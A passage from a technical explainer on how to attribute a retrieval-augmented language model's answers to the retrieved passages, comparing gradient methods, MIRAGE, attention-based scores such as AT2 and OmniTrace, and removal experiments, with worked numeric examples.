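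The scores depend as much on the baseline as on the formula. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists zeros, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as possible baselines for language models, and says that the choice can change the scores dramatically. With retrieved passages, it also matters whether the baseline blanks the question. If it blanks only the passages, the scores divide up the passages' combined effect, but if it blanks the question too, they divide up a larger change, much of which has nothing to do with the passages.

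*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the search system, scoring the query and each document separately while holding the other inputs fixed. This works because the search system compares each document with the query independently. In the answering model, the same design would make each passage's scores add up to the effect of blanking that passage while the others stayed in place. That is the same effect leave-one-out measures, so this method would also miss two passages that state the same fact.

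### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the raw score of the output and passes it back one layer at a time. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the shares in every layer add up to that score. If a neuron holds 2 units of relevance and two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its total of 4, a simple version of the rule passes 1.5 back to the first input and 0.5 to the second. Recent versions need only one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), a study of forecasting models, writes LRP as the input multiplied by a gradient that is computed with altered rules for attention and certain other layers.

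Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that produce the same output for every possible input. This is a fault if the scores are meant to measure how the output depends on the input, since that dependence is identical in both networks. But the networks may compute their outputs differently, so scores meant to measure internal use of the input could reasonably differ.

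### Why this word and not another

Given the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". An ordinary saliency map usually gives the highest score to the last word, "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model predicts "barking" rather than "walking" or "crying".

Yin and Neubig therefore compare the chosen token with an alternative that they call the foil. Their contrastive gradient measures the difference between the two outputs:

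g*(xᵢ) = ∇_{xᵢ} [q(y | x) − q(y_foil | x)]

Either kind of score is then computed as before, with g* in place of g. "Dog" stands out when the foil is "crying", and "stop" stands out when it is "walking". Influences that favour the target and the foil equally cancel out.

They tested this on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion), using pairs of sentences that differ by one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" makes "themselves" right and "herself" wrong. Contrastive scores generally ranked such deciding words higher than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores did not always beat random ones. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. That is encouraging for retrieved text, where the evidence may be thousands of tokens before the answer.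 But the test measures whether scores identify the word that should determine the prediction under the rules of grammar, and GPT-2 may have relied on something else.

For retrieved passages, a natural foil is the word the model would have written without them. If the model writes "Berlin" with the passages and would have written "Bonn" without them, the contrastive gradient shows which passage tokens most affect the choice between the two.

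### MIRAGE, step by step

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) build citations from this idea in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their method, MIRAGE, adapts an earlier machine translation method and works on an answer the model has already written.

The first step finds the answer tokens that the context affected. For each token, MIRAGE compares the model's predictions with all the passages in the prompt and with none of them, keeping the question and the answer so far the same. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

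mᵢ = Σ_v P_ctx(v) log [P_ctx(v) / P_no-ctx(v)]

where v runs over every token that could come next. It is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. If only two tokens were possible and the passages raised the first from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence would be 1.76. If they raised it from 0.8 to 0.9, it would be about 0.04.

In the second step, an answer token counts as context-sensitive if its score is at least the mean plus one standard deviation of the scores in that example. Qi and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold, which they tuned on examples where people had marked the supporting documents. This tuning favours citations that people find plausible, whether or not the model used the cited documents.

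Third, for each selected token yᵢ, MIRAGE finds the foil, the token the model would have written at that point without the passages. It then puts the passages back in the prompt and computes the gradient of p(yᵢ) − p(foil) with respect to each context token's embedding. The L2 norm of that gradient is the context token's score.

The fourth step keeps only the highest scores, either the top K or the top few percent. In the fifth step, MIRAGE cites every document that contains at least one of the remaining tokens. A sentence with several selected tokens gets the union of their documents, and a sentence with none gets no citation.

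Take an invented answer of five tokens, "The capital is Berlin" and a full stop, with three documents of three tokens each.

| Answer token | The | capital | is | Berlin | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation about 1.15, so the threshold is about 1.85 and only "Berlin" passes. Suppose the foil is "Bonn" and the gradient norms are as follows.

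| Document | Gradient norms of its tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 |

With K = 3, the filter keeps 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The first belongs to document 1 and the other two to document 2, so the sentence cites both. With K = 1, the filter keeps only 0.9, so the sentence cites document 1 alone, even though the model is the same.

MIRAGE needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each selected token. This takes little compute for a short answer, but a long answer with forty selected tokens needs forty backward passes, while ContextCite scores the whole answer with 32 forward passes. The backward passes do give more detail, since each one links a particular word to specific tokens in the documents.

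### What MIRAGE's scores can and cannot show

The first step is itself a removal experiment. It removes all the passages at once, so it can detect reliance on a fact that several of them repeat, which leave-one-out would miss. But like other methods that rescore a fixed answer, it can miss influence that passes through earlier words of the answer.

Because the threshold is relative, a token can also pass when the passages barely changed its prediction. If all five KL scores in the example were divided by 100, the threshold would be too, and "Berlin" would still pass with a score of 0.03. The model could probably have answered from stored knowledge in that case, so the foil would usually be "Berlin" as well. Then p(yᵢ) − p(foil) is zero whatever the passages contain, and so is its gradient for every token. The formula gives no ranking, so software needs another rule for these cases, where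 readers would most like to know whether a citation is post-rationalized.

The third step also loses the direction of influence. A norm is never negative, so a token that pushed the model towards "Bonn" can score as highly as one that pushed it towards "Berlin". In the example, document 2 might have pushed the model towards the wrong city and still been cited. Yin and Neubig left gradient norms out of a study with human readers partly because the scores don't show direction. Gradient times input keeps the sign, but it is still only an estimate of influence.

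Saturation affects the size of the scores. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, so that the probability of the first is a logistic function of the difference z between their raw scores:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), dp/dz = p(1 − p)

Every gradient of p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the same passage gets a score about 25 times smaller when the model is confident. Using log p doesn't help much, since its factor is 1 − p, which also falls to 0.01. Using z removes the factor.

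With only two candidates, the factor is the same for every token in the context, so it can't change their order. MIRAGE largely avoids this effect because it ranks the context separately for each answer token. If a map adds up raw gradients over a whole answer, the words the model was least sure of will dominate the total. Flat regions deeper in the network are a more serious problem, because they can hide one passage while leaving another visible, and choosing a different output does not remove them.

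Adding scores within a passage raises a similar difficulty, because many low scores can outweigh one high score. A passage of 200 tokens that each score 0.01 has a total of 2. A passage of 50 tokens, with one score of 0.9 and the rest at 0.01, has a total of 1.39, although its average and maximum are both higher. MIRAGE doesn't add scores, but length still matters because a long document has more chances to get one token through the filter. If "top 5%" means 5% of the tokens, 30 tokens pass in a context of 600, and any one of them is enough for a citation.

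Qi and colleagues argue that methods using a model's internals are intrinsically more faithful than an outside checker, because they draw on information that took part in the prediction. That is a good reason to expect them to do better, but a score based on the right information can still misrank the passages. Testing every combination of context elements would be impractical for individual tokens, as they say, but their long-answer experiments gave the model only five documents per question, and 32 runs cover every combination of five. MIRAGE's citations agreed well with human annotators on short answers, but the annotators judged whether passages supported the answer, which doesn't show whether the model relied on them. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of gradient method can change how faithful the citations are, and that they tested no model above seven billion parameters.

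### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that replacing the plain gradient with integrated gradients can give worse answers for some questions. Its main theorem covers attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients have both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

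Suppose someone wants to know how the output behaves when one input changes slightly, for instance whether it rises or falls, and has only the attribution scores to go on. Call the rate at which they correctly recognise the first behaviour the specificity, and the rate for the second the sensitivity, taking the worst case over all models in both. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

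Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

The proof relies on how freely a neural network's output can vary between the baseline and the actual input. With a single input feature, completeness forces the score to equal F(x) − F(x′). One model's output might rise steeply from the baseline and then fall gently near x, while another's might stay flat and rise only near x. If the two models have the same outputs at x′ and at x, they get the same score, although a small increase in x lowers the first model's output and raises the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a flexible enough class of models contains such a pair for any two behaviours one might want to tell apart.

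The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. The paper proves that, for small enough changes, the gradient can always be used to determine whether an output is sensitive to an input. Its experiments used five datasets of tables and three of images, but none of text. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did noticeably better than chance on the images.

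Deleting a passage is a large change, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but a similar ambiguity appears. Let a and b run from 0 to 1 as passages A and B go from absent to fully present. Three invented models each output 1 with both passages and 0 with neither.

| How the model uses the passages | Output | Gradient for A with both present | Integrated gradient for A | Fall when A alone is removed |
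|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds their effects | (a + b) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Needs either one | min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Needs both | max(0, a + b − 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Integrated gradients give A the same score of 0.5 in all three cases, so the score doesn't show whether removing A would matter. The plain gradient happens to match the last column because each output changes linearly as A is gradually removed. The plain gradient failed for the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is not linear.

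Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question to answer, then running the model enough times to answer it. In one of their examples, checking whether a model reacts to small changes in ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs, because the change that matters could lie anywhere in the range. A question about dependence on one passage can be much narrower. Two forward passes, one with passage 3 and one without it, are enough to show whether removing the passage lowers the probability of "Berlin", and no theorem about attribution rules out this test.

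*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a separate result, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. The result concerns families of models that perform about equally well but rely on different features. Retrieved passages often repeat each other, but someone asking why a particular model gave a particular answer doesn't need a ranking that also holds for other models.

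### Combined and learned scores

Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM (2026) combines gradients with attention. Attention computes a weighted sum of numbers that carry information from earlier tokens. Grad-ELLM multiplies each token's contribution to this sum by the gradient of the next token's raw score, and sets negative totals to zero. A heavily weighted token therefore scores low if its contribution barely affects the output. Huang and Chan tested it on reviews, short questions and open-ended writing, and found that most of the methods they compared beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text.

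Other researchers learn the scores by trial and error. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, look for the parts of a model that matter most for a given behaviour. Their method gives every part a score, starting at zero, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a budget k at random, meaning the number of parts to leave intact.
2. Turn the scores into a mask of values between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
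3. Run the model with each part's activity blended, according to its mask value, with its activity on a different input.
4. Use the gradient to adjust the scores so that the blended model behaves more like the original.

The mask value for a part with score s is σ(s + c), where σ is the logistic function and c is the number that makes the values add up to the budget k. With three parts scoring 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives mask values of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every value rises with the budget, but the ranking of the parts must stay the same.

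Arora and colleagues prove that the first gradient of this training is a version of gradient times input, and that a single training step gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients. The later steps distinguish the method by correcting the scores against what the model does when its parts are actually disturbed. On a public benchmark for finding important components, the method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. Arora and colleagues reply to Bilodeau and colleagues that their scores form only a ranking, so they need not add up to any particular total, and that the training optimises the task the user has defined.

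The method scores components and weights inside the model, but citations need scores for passages. Each passage could be given a mask value and the masks trained in the same way, but this would rarely be worthwhile for a single answer. On the larger version of their benchmark, Arora and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps, several times the 1,024 runs needed to test every subset of ten passages. Learned masks make more sense for hundreds of separate sentences, which have too many subsets to test. Even then, if two sentences stated the same fact and either were enough on its own, their order would be arbitrary.

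## Attention weights as a record of what the model read

A language model computes attention weights as it writes, so unlike gradients, they don't require a backward pass. For each token of the answer, they record how heavily the model weighted every earlier token. Adding up the weights inside a passage gives that passage a score with almost no extra computation. For some models, these scores predict the effect of removing a passage nearly as well as removal experiments do. For others, they predict it poorly unless researchers first work out which weights to count.

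### How an attention weight works

Current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its state. Most of the arithmetic treats each token separately, and only attention moves information from one token to another. Each layer runs attention many times in parallel, in units called heads. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which takes text, images, audio and video as input, has 28 layers of 28 heads, or 784 in all.

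For each token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, which gives each of them a match score m. It then turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values v:

aᵢ = exp(mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ)

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Three tokens with match scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output updates the current token's state, which then goes to the next layer.

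A large weight doesn't guarantee a large influence, because the attention head multiplies it by the token's value vector. Suppose a head gives a comma a weight of 0.6 and "Berlin" a weight of 0.1, but the comma's value vector has length 0.2 and that of "Berlin" has length 5. A map of the weights would highlight the comma, even though it contributes only 0.12 to the output and "Berlin" contributes 0.5.

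Attention weights are also hard to interpret because a token's state in the later layers contains information from other tokens. In many RAG prompts the question comes after the passages, so an early layer can copy "Berlin" from a passage into the state of the question's last word. If a later layer reads the name from that state, the weight goes to the question, and the passage that supplied the name gets little.

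Some tokens also attract weight regardless of their meaning. The weights in a head must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful to that head. Often it goes to the first token of the prompt or to punctuation. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks, and a sink inside a passage raises that passage's score for reasons unrelated to its content.

### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

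Researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's output before today's language models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied small recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and update a running summary after each word. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of these summaries, which determined the output. Most tasks were classification, such as judging whether a film review was positive, though some required answering questions about a text.

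They first compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores for each word. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words, 0 if they agree on half the pairs and −1 if they agree on none. For film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out. For questions about CNN news articles, the averages were only 0.20 and 0.16. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

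Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network lowered the agreement between attention and gradients by mixing information from different words. Its summary at each word can contain information from the whole text, so a weight on that summary isn't a weight on the word. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, the agreement rose to about 0.65 on film reviews and 0.48 on the news questions.

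In their other experiment, the researchers changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. For one negative review, the model put much of its weight on "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. They found a very different set of weights, concentrated on "was", that also gave 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random moved the score by a median of only 0.006. They argued that if both sets of weights lead to the same prediction, a heatmap of the first set can't show why the model made it.

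Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out but rejected the conclusion from the changed weights. A network learns its attention layer together with the rest of its parameters, but Jain and Wallace had replaced that layer's output by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce the alternative weights. A classifier that reduces a 179-word review to one number can also reach that number in many ways. Wiegreffe and Pinter held that attention could still offer *an* explanation without being the only one.

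They ran four tests of their own. The simplest forced the network to weight all words equally. On two news datasets this barely reduced F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, which fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. Attention contributed so little on these datasets that changing the weights could not show whether they explained the network's predictions. On hospital notes about diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention did matter. They also retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights varied when no one deliberately changed them. The weights varied a lot for notes from patients without diabetes, which made the hand-picked alternatives look less remarkable.

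In the third test, they transferred the attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes notes, this model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with weights from the recurrent network. Finally, they trained complete networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights. They found such networks, but the new weights differed less from the originals than the hand-picked ones had. In the simple model, the new weights usually did worse than the originals, scoring 0.503 on the diabetes notes, although they did equally well on notes about anaemia.

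These transfers show that the weights pick out words that are useful for the task, but not that the original network relied on those words. A list of informative words would help the simple model regardless of how the list was made.

In their 2020 position paper, *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova observed that people who present attention as an explanation usually want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction. They argued that there was no compelling reason to choose attention for that purpose over gradients and similar methods, which were designed for it.

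None of this settles the matter for current language models. In a recurrent network, information spreads along the text before it reaches the attention layer, so moving the weight from "waste" to "was" may change little because the summary at "was" also reflects the complaint. In a transformer, information moves between positions only through attention. If every head in every layer gave a passage zero weight, its content could not reach the answer, and some removal experiments hide passages this way. But the information can travel through hundreds of heads across many layers, so there is no single set of weights to examine.

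The kind of output also matters. Many different weightings can produce the same verdict on a film, but a model that names a city needs a source for the name. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that the most open-ended of the original tasks, answering questions about CNN articles, was also hard to manipulate by shuffling the weights.

### From weights to passage scores

The simplest passage score is average attention, which averages the weights over all heads and layers, then sums them over the passage and answer tokens. It treats every head as equally informative and ignores information that reached the answer through other tokens.

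Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced in 2020, tries to follow those indirect routes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues included it among the methods they compared with ContextCite. It averages the heads within each layer to get a table of weights A, where row i shows how token i weights the others. A transformer also carries each token's own state forward from layer to layer, so rollout mixes the table with the identity matrix I, which stands for a token keeping its own information. It then multiplies the layers together:

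Âₗ = ½Aₗ + ½I

R = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

Suppose a model has two layers. In the first, the question gives the passage a weight of 0.8 and itself 0.2, and the answer position weights only itself. In the second, the answer position gives the question 0.9 and the passage 0.1. Average attention from the answer to the passage is (0 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.05. After mixing, the second-layer weights from the answer are 0.45 to the question and 0.05 to the passage, and the question's first-layer weight on the passage is 0.4. Rollout therefore gives the passage

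0.45 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.23

Like the attribution graphs described earlier, rollout multiplies scores along each path and adds up the paths. But it assumes that a weight shows how much information moved, so small values and attention sinks distort it too. It also gives the start of the prompt a growing share of the total over dozens of layers, because the first token can only weight itself and keeps any share that reaches it.

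Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, first posted in April and revised in October, keep the plain average but restrict it to the last third of the layers. If A_t^(ℓ,h)(i) is the weight that head h in layer ℓ gives to input position i while the model predicts answer token t, the average is

a_t(i) = [1 / (|L_late| × H)] × Σ_{ℓ in L_late} Σ_h A_t^(ℓ,h)(i)

where L_late is the set of late layers and H is the number of heads in each. The score of passage S for answer sentence C is the total weight that the sentence's tokens give to the passage's tokens:

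s(S) = Σ_{t in C} Σ_{i in S} a_t(i)

The same formula works for images and for one-second pieces of audio or video, which also enter the model as series of tokens. The score for a whole answer is the sum of the scores for its sentences.

An alternative to adding up each passage's weights is to link each answer token to the single input token with the highest weight and count these links as votes. The two methods can disagree. If one passage has a token with a weight of 0.12 and another has forty tokens with 0.01 each, the first gets the vote, but the second has the higher total, 0.40. Yan and colleagues found that with video, where a second of footage fills hundreds of positions, the question's text received about 98% of the votes when it was eligible for them. Votes and totals did about equally well on documents for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model for which they had developed the voting method.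 On another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, voting lost 86% of the effect on audio.

OmniTrace labels a passage as a source if its score is at least 1.5 times the average for the other passages. It compares images only with other images. The rule is relative, like MIRAGE's threshold, so a passage can qualify even if the whole set received little attention. In the document tests, nearly every answer had at least one passage labeled as a source.

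### Learning which heads to count

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) begin by observing that attention heads do different jobs. They gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, an account of an American football game and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. The model answered 21 yards and added in a second sentence that he had kicked three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. While it wrote that sentence, one head in layer 19 gave large weights to "27", "21" and "25" in the account. Two other heads gave weight to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging the weights across all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

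Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient θ and scores a passage by the weighted sum

score(S) = Σ_ℓ Σ_h θ_ℓh × Attn_ℓh(S)

where Attn_ℓh(S) is the total weight that head h in layer ℓ gives to the passage, averaged over the answer's tokens. Suppose one head gives passage A a weight of 0.6 and passage B nothing, and a second head gives A 0.1 and B 0.7. A plain average scores both passages 0.35. Coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 give A 0.55 and B 0.07.

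To fit the coefficients, the researchers hid 32 random subsets of the context for each of 2,000 training examples and recorded the probability of the original answer each time. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining text correlated as closely as possible with the logit of that probability. AT2 reuses these coefficients for every answer the model gives, whereas ContextCite fits new weights for each one.

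Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as ContextCite uses for 2,000 answers at its usual 32 passes each. Once trained, AT2 scores an answer in less than half the time of one forward pass, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights because an efficient implementation didn't store them.

### Attention and gradients against removal

The ContextCite and AT2 experiments both measured how far the answer's probability falls when the top-scoring text is removed (the top-k drop) and how well the scores rank random removals (the LDS).

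In the ContextCite experiments, average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. It was still the best attention-based method, ahead of rollout. Gradients did not beat ContextCite on any model, even when ContextCite used only 32 passes. Among the gradient methods, the L1 norm did slightly better than the L2 norm, and both beat gradient times input.

In the AT2 experiments, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini answered questions and summarised news. The researchers also used a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, and traced its answers to its written reasoning and any context it had. AT2 consistently did better than average attention and the L1 gradient norm. It did about as well as surrogates fitted to each answer using many removals, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions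 worked about as well as those trained on the task itself.

| Method | Passes needed for each new answer | Result in the removal tests |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate fitted to the answer | 32 to 256 forward | Best or close to best throughout |
| AT2 | Less than one forward, after training | Close to the surrogates |
| Average attention | None | Close to the surrogates on Llama-3-8B, poor on the Phi models |
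| L1 gradient norm | At least one backward | Below AT2 throughout |

These results weaken Bastings and Filippova's case for using gradients rather than attention, at least for the simplest gradient method. They don't show how MIRAGE would have performed, because the researchers took the gradient of the whole statement's probability, while MIRAGE takes it separately for each context-sensitive word and compares that word with a foil.

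The learned coefficients may help explain why plain averaging fails on some models. In Phi-3.5-mini the largest ones cluster in the middle layers, so averaging over all layers probably dilutes the useful heads with many useless ones. In Llama-3.1-8B they are spread more evenly. The researchers found no consistent pattern across models that would let someone choose the right heads without removal data.

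### How OmniTrace did on documents

Yan and colleagues tested their method on 400 questions about long documents. Each prompt contained 15 retrieved items, about ten text passages and five images. They kept the model's answer fixed and hid the two items with the highest scores, replacing text with the same number of blank tokens and images with black ones. They then measured how much the answer's average log-probability per token dropped, and subtracted the drop caused by hiding two random items. The table shows this difference, which they call the lift.

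| Method | Extra passes per answer | Lift, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Lift, MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning between passage and answer | 0 | 0.216 | 0.248 |
| OmniTrace, late layers | 0 | 0.351 | 0.105 |
| OmniTrace, trained head weights | 0, after training | 0.374 | 0.432 |
| Leave-one-out | 16 | 0.368 | 0.451 |
| ContextCite | 33 | 0.389 | 0.453 |

A lift of 0.351 means that hiding the chosen items made each answer token about 30% less likely, on average, than hiding random ones did. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, reading the late layers achieved 95% of leave-one-out's lift on documents, 96% on video and 77% on audio, without the extra passes that leave-one-out needs. The claim that a single pass recovers 77–96% of leave-one-out's effect is based on these figures.

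That range depends on how much of the input the test hides. The video figure comes from hiding the top fifth of each clip, which gave a lift of only 0.016 for both methods. When the researchers hid a tenth, attention had half the effect of leave-one-out, but when they hid half the clip, attention did better, with a lift of 0.027 compared with 0.020. The reversal is probably due to neighbouring seconds of video showing much the same thing. Leave-one-out therefore gives each of them a low score, while attention can give several of them high scores.

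On MiniCPM-o 4.5, the same late-layer formula recovered only 23% of leave-one-out's effect on documents. Comparing the passages with the answer by meaning, without consulting the model, recovered more than twice as much. Yan and colleagues had chosen the late layers using video questions with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and that choice did not transfer. When they trained a weight for every head, following AT2, they recovered 96%. About four-fifths of the trained weight was outside the late layers, so the information was in the model's attention, but in heads that the original formula ignored.

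About half of the trained weights for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B were negative, so extra attention from those heads lowers a passage's score. A map built this way predicts the effect of removing a passage, rather than simply recording where the attention went. Yan and colleagues trained the weights on other questions from the same benchmark and hid items the same way as in the test. That is a fair check on new questions of the same kind, but it doesn't show that the weights would work on different documents, as AT2's coefficients did.

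How experimenters hide a passage can affect the result more than which passage they hide. When Yan and colleagues replaced every token of one random text passage with the same average embedding, the log-probability per answer token fell by 1.70, compared with 0.03 when they used blanks. The 1.70 fall was the same whichever passage they chose. The model was reacting to the strange input, so a test built on that replacement would not have measured reliance.

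### Longer passages get higher scores

Adding up attention favours longer passages, as adding up gradient scores does, because even tokens that contribute nothing usually receive a little weight. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the rank correlation between an item's score and its number of tokens was 0.51 for OmniTrace, compared with 0.09 for leave-one-out and 0.14 for ContextCite. Images may explain part of the gap, because they take up hundreds of tokens and a text passage takes only a few dozen. OmniTrace ranked an image first for 59% of the questions and leave-one-out for 48%. The bias among text passages alone could therefore be larger or smaller than 0.51 suggests.

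Dividing each score by the passage's length overcorrected: the correlation with length became −0.60, short passages moved to the top, and the lift fell from 0.348 to 0.224. So Yan and colleagues kept the sum and reported the bias. With trained head weights, the correlation was 0.08, in line with the measured effects, presumably because the training discounts heads that spread their weight over everything.

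### What the removal tests reward

A method does well in all these comparisons if it gives high scores to passages whose removal makes the answer less likely, so the comparisons provide evidence about which passages the answer depends on. Attention might also reveal internal use that removal misses. When two passages state the same fact, the attention weights could be higher on the one the model took it from, but a removal test would not detect this because the other still supplies the fact. Head weights trained on removal data have the same limitation.

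Attention scores also treat the effects of passages as if they added up. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry acknowledge that AT2 cannot represent interactions, such as two passages that are useful only together. They also point out that attention contributes to the probabilities of all possible next tokens, from which the software then picks one. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to text relevant to both, so a passage about dogs may still score highly when the model writes "cat". MIRAGE's foil deals with this case, but plain attention has no equivalent.

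On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Yan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.60 between a sentence's total attention to all the passages and how much the sentence depended on them. This total could help flag answers that come from the model's stored knowledge, but with a correlation of that size, it would misrank many individual sentences.

A high score doesn't show what the model did with a passage. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two passages, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2's scores to discard most of the prompt and had the model answer again. Its answers improved, and by more than when they chose the passages with a 32-pass surrogate or average attention. The passages they kept were the ones that had led to the original answers, including the wrong ones. In their earlier ContextCite work, they had suggested that a model can find the right passages but misread them when other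 text distracts it. If so, those passages would score highly both before and after the answer was corrected.

In one of the AT2 examples, Phi-3.5-mini contradicted itself. Asked a HotpotQA question about whether *Life* and *Strictly Slots* were both monthly magazines in 1998, it answered that they were not, because *Life* was not a monthly in 1998, and then wrote that *Life* had been published monthly after 1978. An attention map could trace both statements to the passage about *Life*, and a removal experiment could confirm that they depended on it, but neither method would reveal the contradiction.

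## Controlled-knowledge experiments: when the model already knows the answer

Stored knowledge can hide a passage's effect in a removal experiment. Suppose two models read a passage that gives the year a bridge opened, but only one of them learned the year in training. Below are invented probabilities for the correct year.

| Model | Without the passage | With the passage | Removal effect | Fall in log-probability | Fall in logit |
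|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact is new | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 3.84 | 6.48 |
| Fact is known | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The passage supports the answer equally well in both cases, but removing it has an effect about thirty times smaller when the model already knows the fact. On the logit scale, which ContextCite uses, the effect is about seventeen times smaller.

A low score is ambiguous, because an irrelevant passage would also score near zero. Running the model with no passages helps to interpret the score. If the answer is still likely, the model could have produced it from stored knowledge. If the answer becomes unlikely even though each passage scored low on its own, the passages probably repeat one another.

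### Is the low score a mistake?

The figure of 0.03 is correct as a measure of dependence, because the second model would very probably have given the same year without the passage. But it could badly misstate internal use, since the model may have taken the year from the passage and used its memory only when the passage was removed. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the usual interpretation of such tests, which is that a token has no influence if changing or removing it leaves the output's probability the same. That inference is safe only if nothing else can take the token's place.

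In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) treat the low score as a failure. They want a supporting passage to score highly whether or not the model already knows its content. In their example, a passage correctly states that the command df.append() works in version 1 of pandas, a data analysis library. If the model already knows this, the passage may get a low score, and software that filters passages by score could discard the evidence a user needs to check the answer.

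That is a real risk for software that chooses evidence for readers. However, a score that doesn't account for what the model already knows is closer to measuring support than reliance. It would also obscure the useful fact that the answer would have been the same without the passage.

### Implanting the knowledge

Outsiders rarely know what a public model learned in training, so Trinh and colleagues added the knowledge themselves. They fine-tuned three open-weight models (LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B), training them a little further on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They could then compare each model before and after this training.

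The test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six passages, three from the fine-tuning collection and three from a collection the models never saw during fine-tuning. GPT-4o rated candidate passages for relevance and joined the chosen six into one continuous document. With no passages, LLaMA3-8B answered 42.2% of questions correctly before fine-tuning and 76.6% after. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 96.8%.

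The researchers tested ContextCite and three other attribution methods. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out. TracLLM searches for the important passages by repeatedly splitting the context in half, and scores each part by removing it and by presenting it alone. TokenShapley compares the model's internal states at the answer's tokens with those at each passage's tokens. None of the four uses gradients or attention weights, so the results do not test saliency maps directly.

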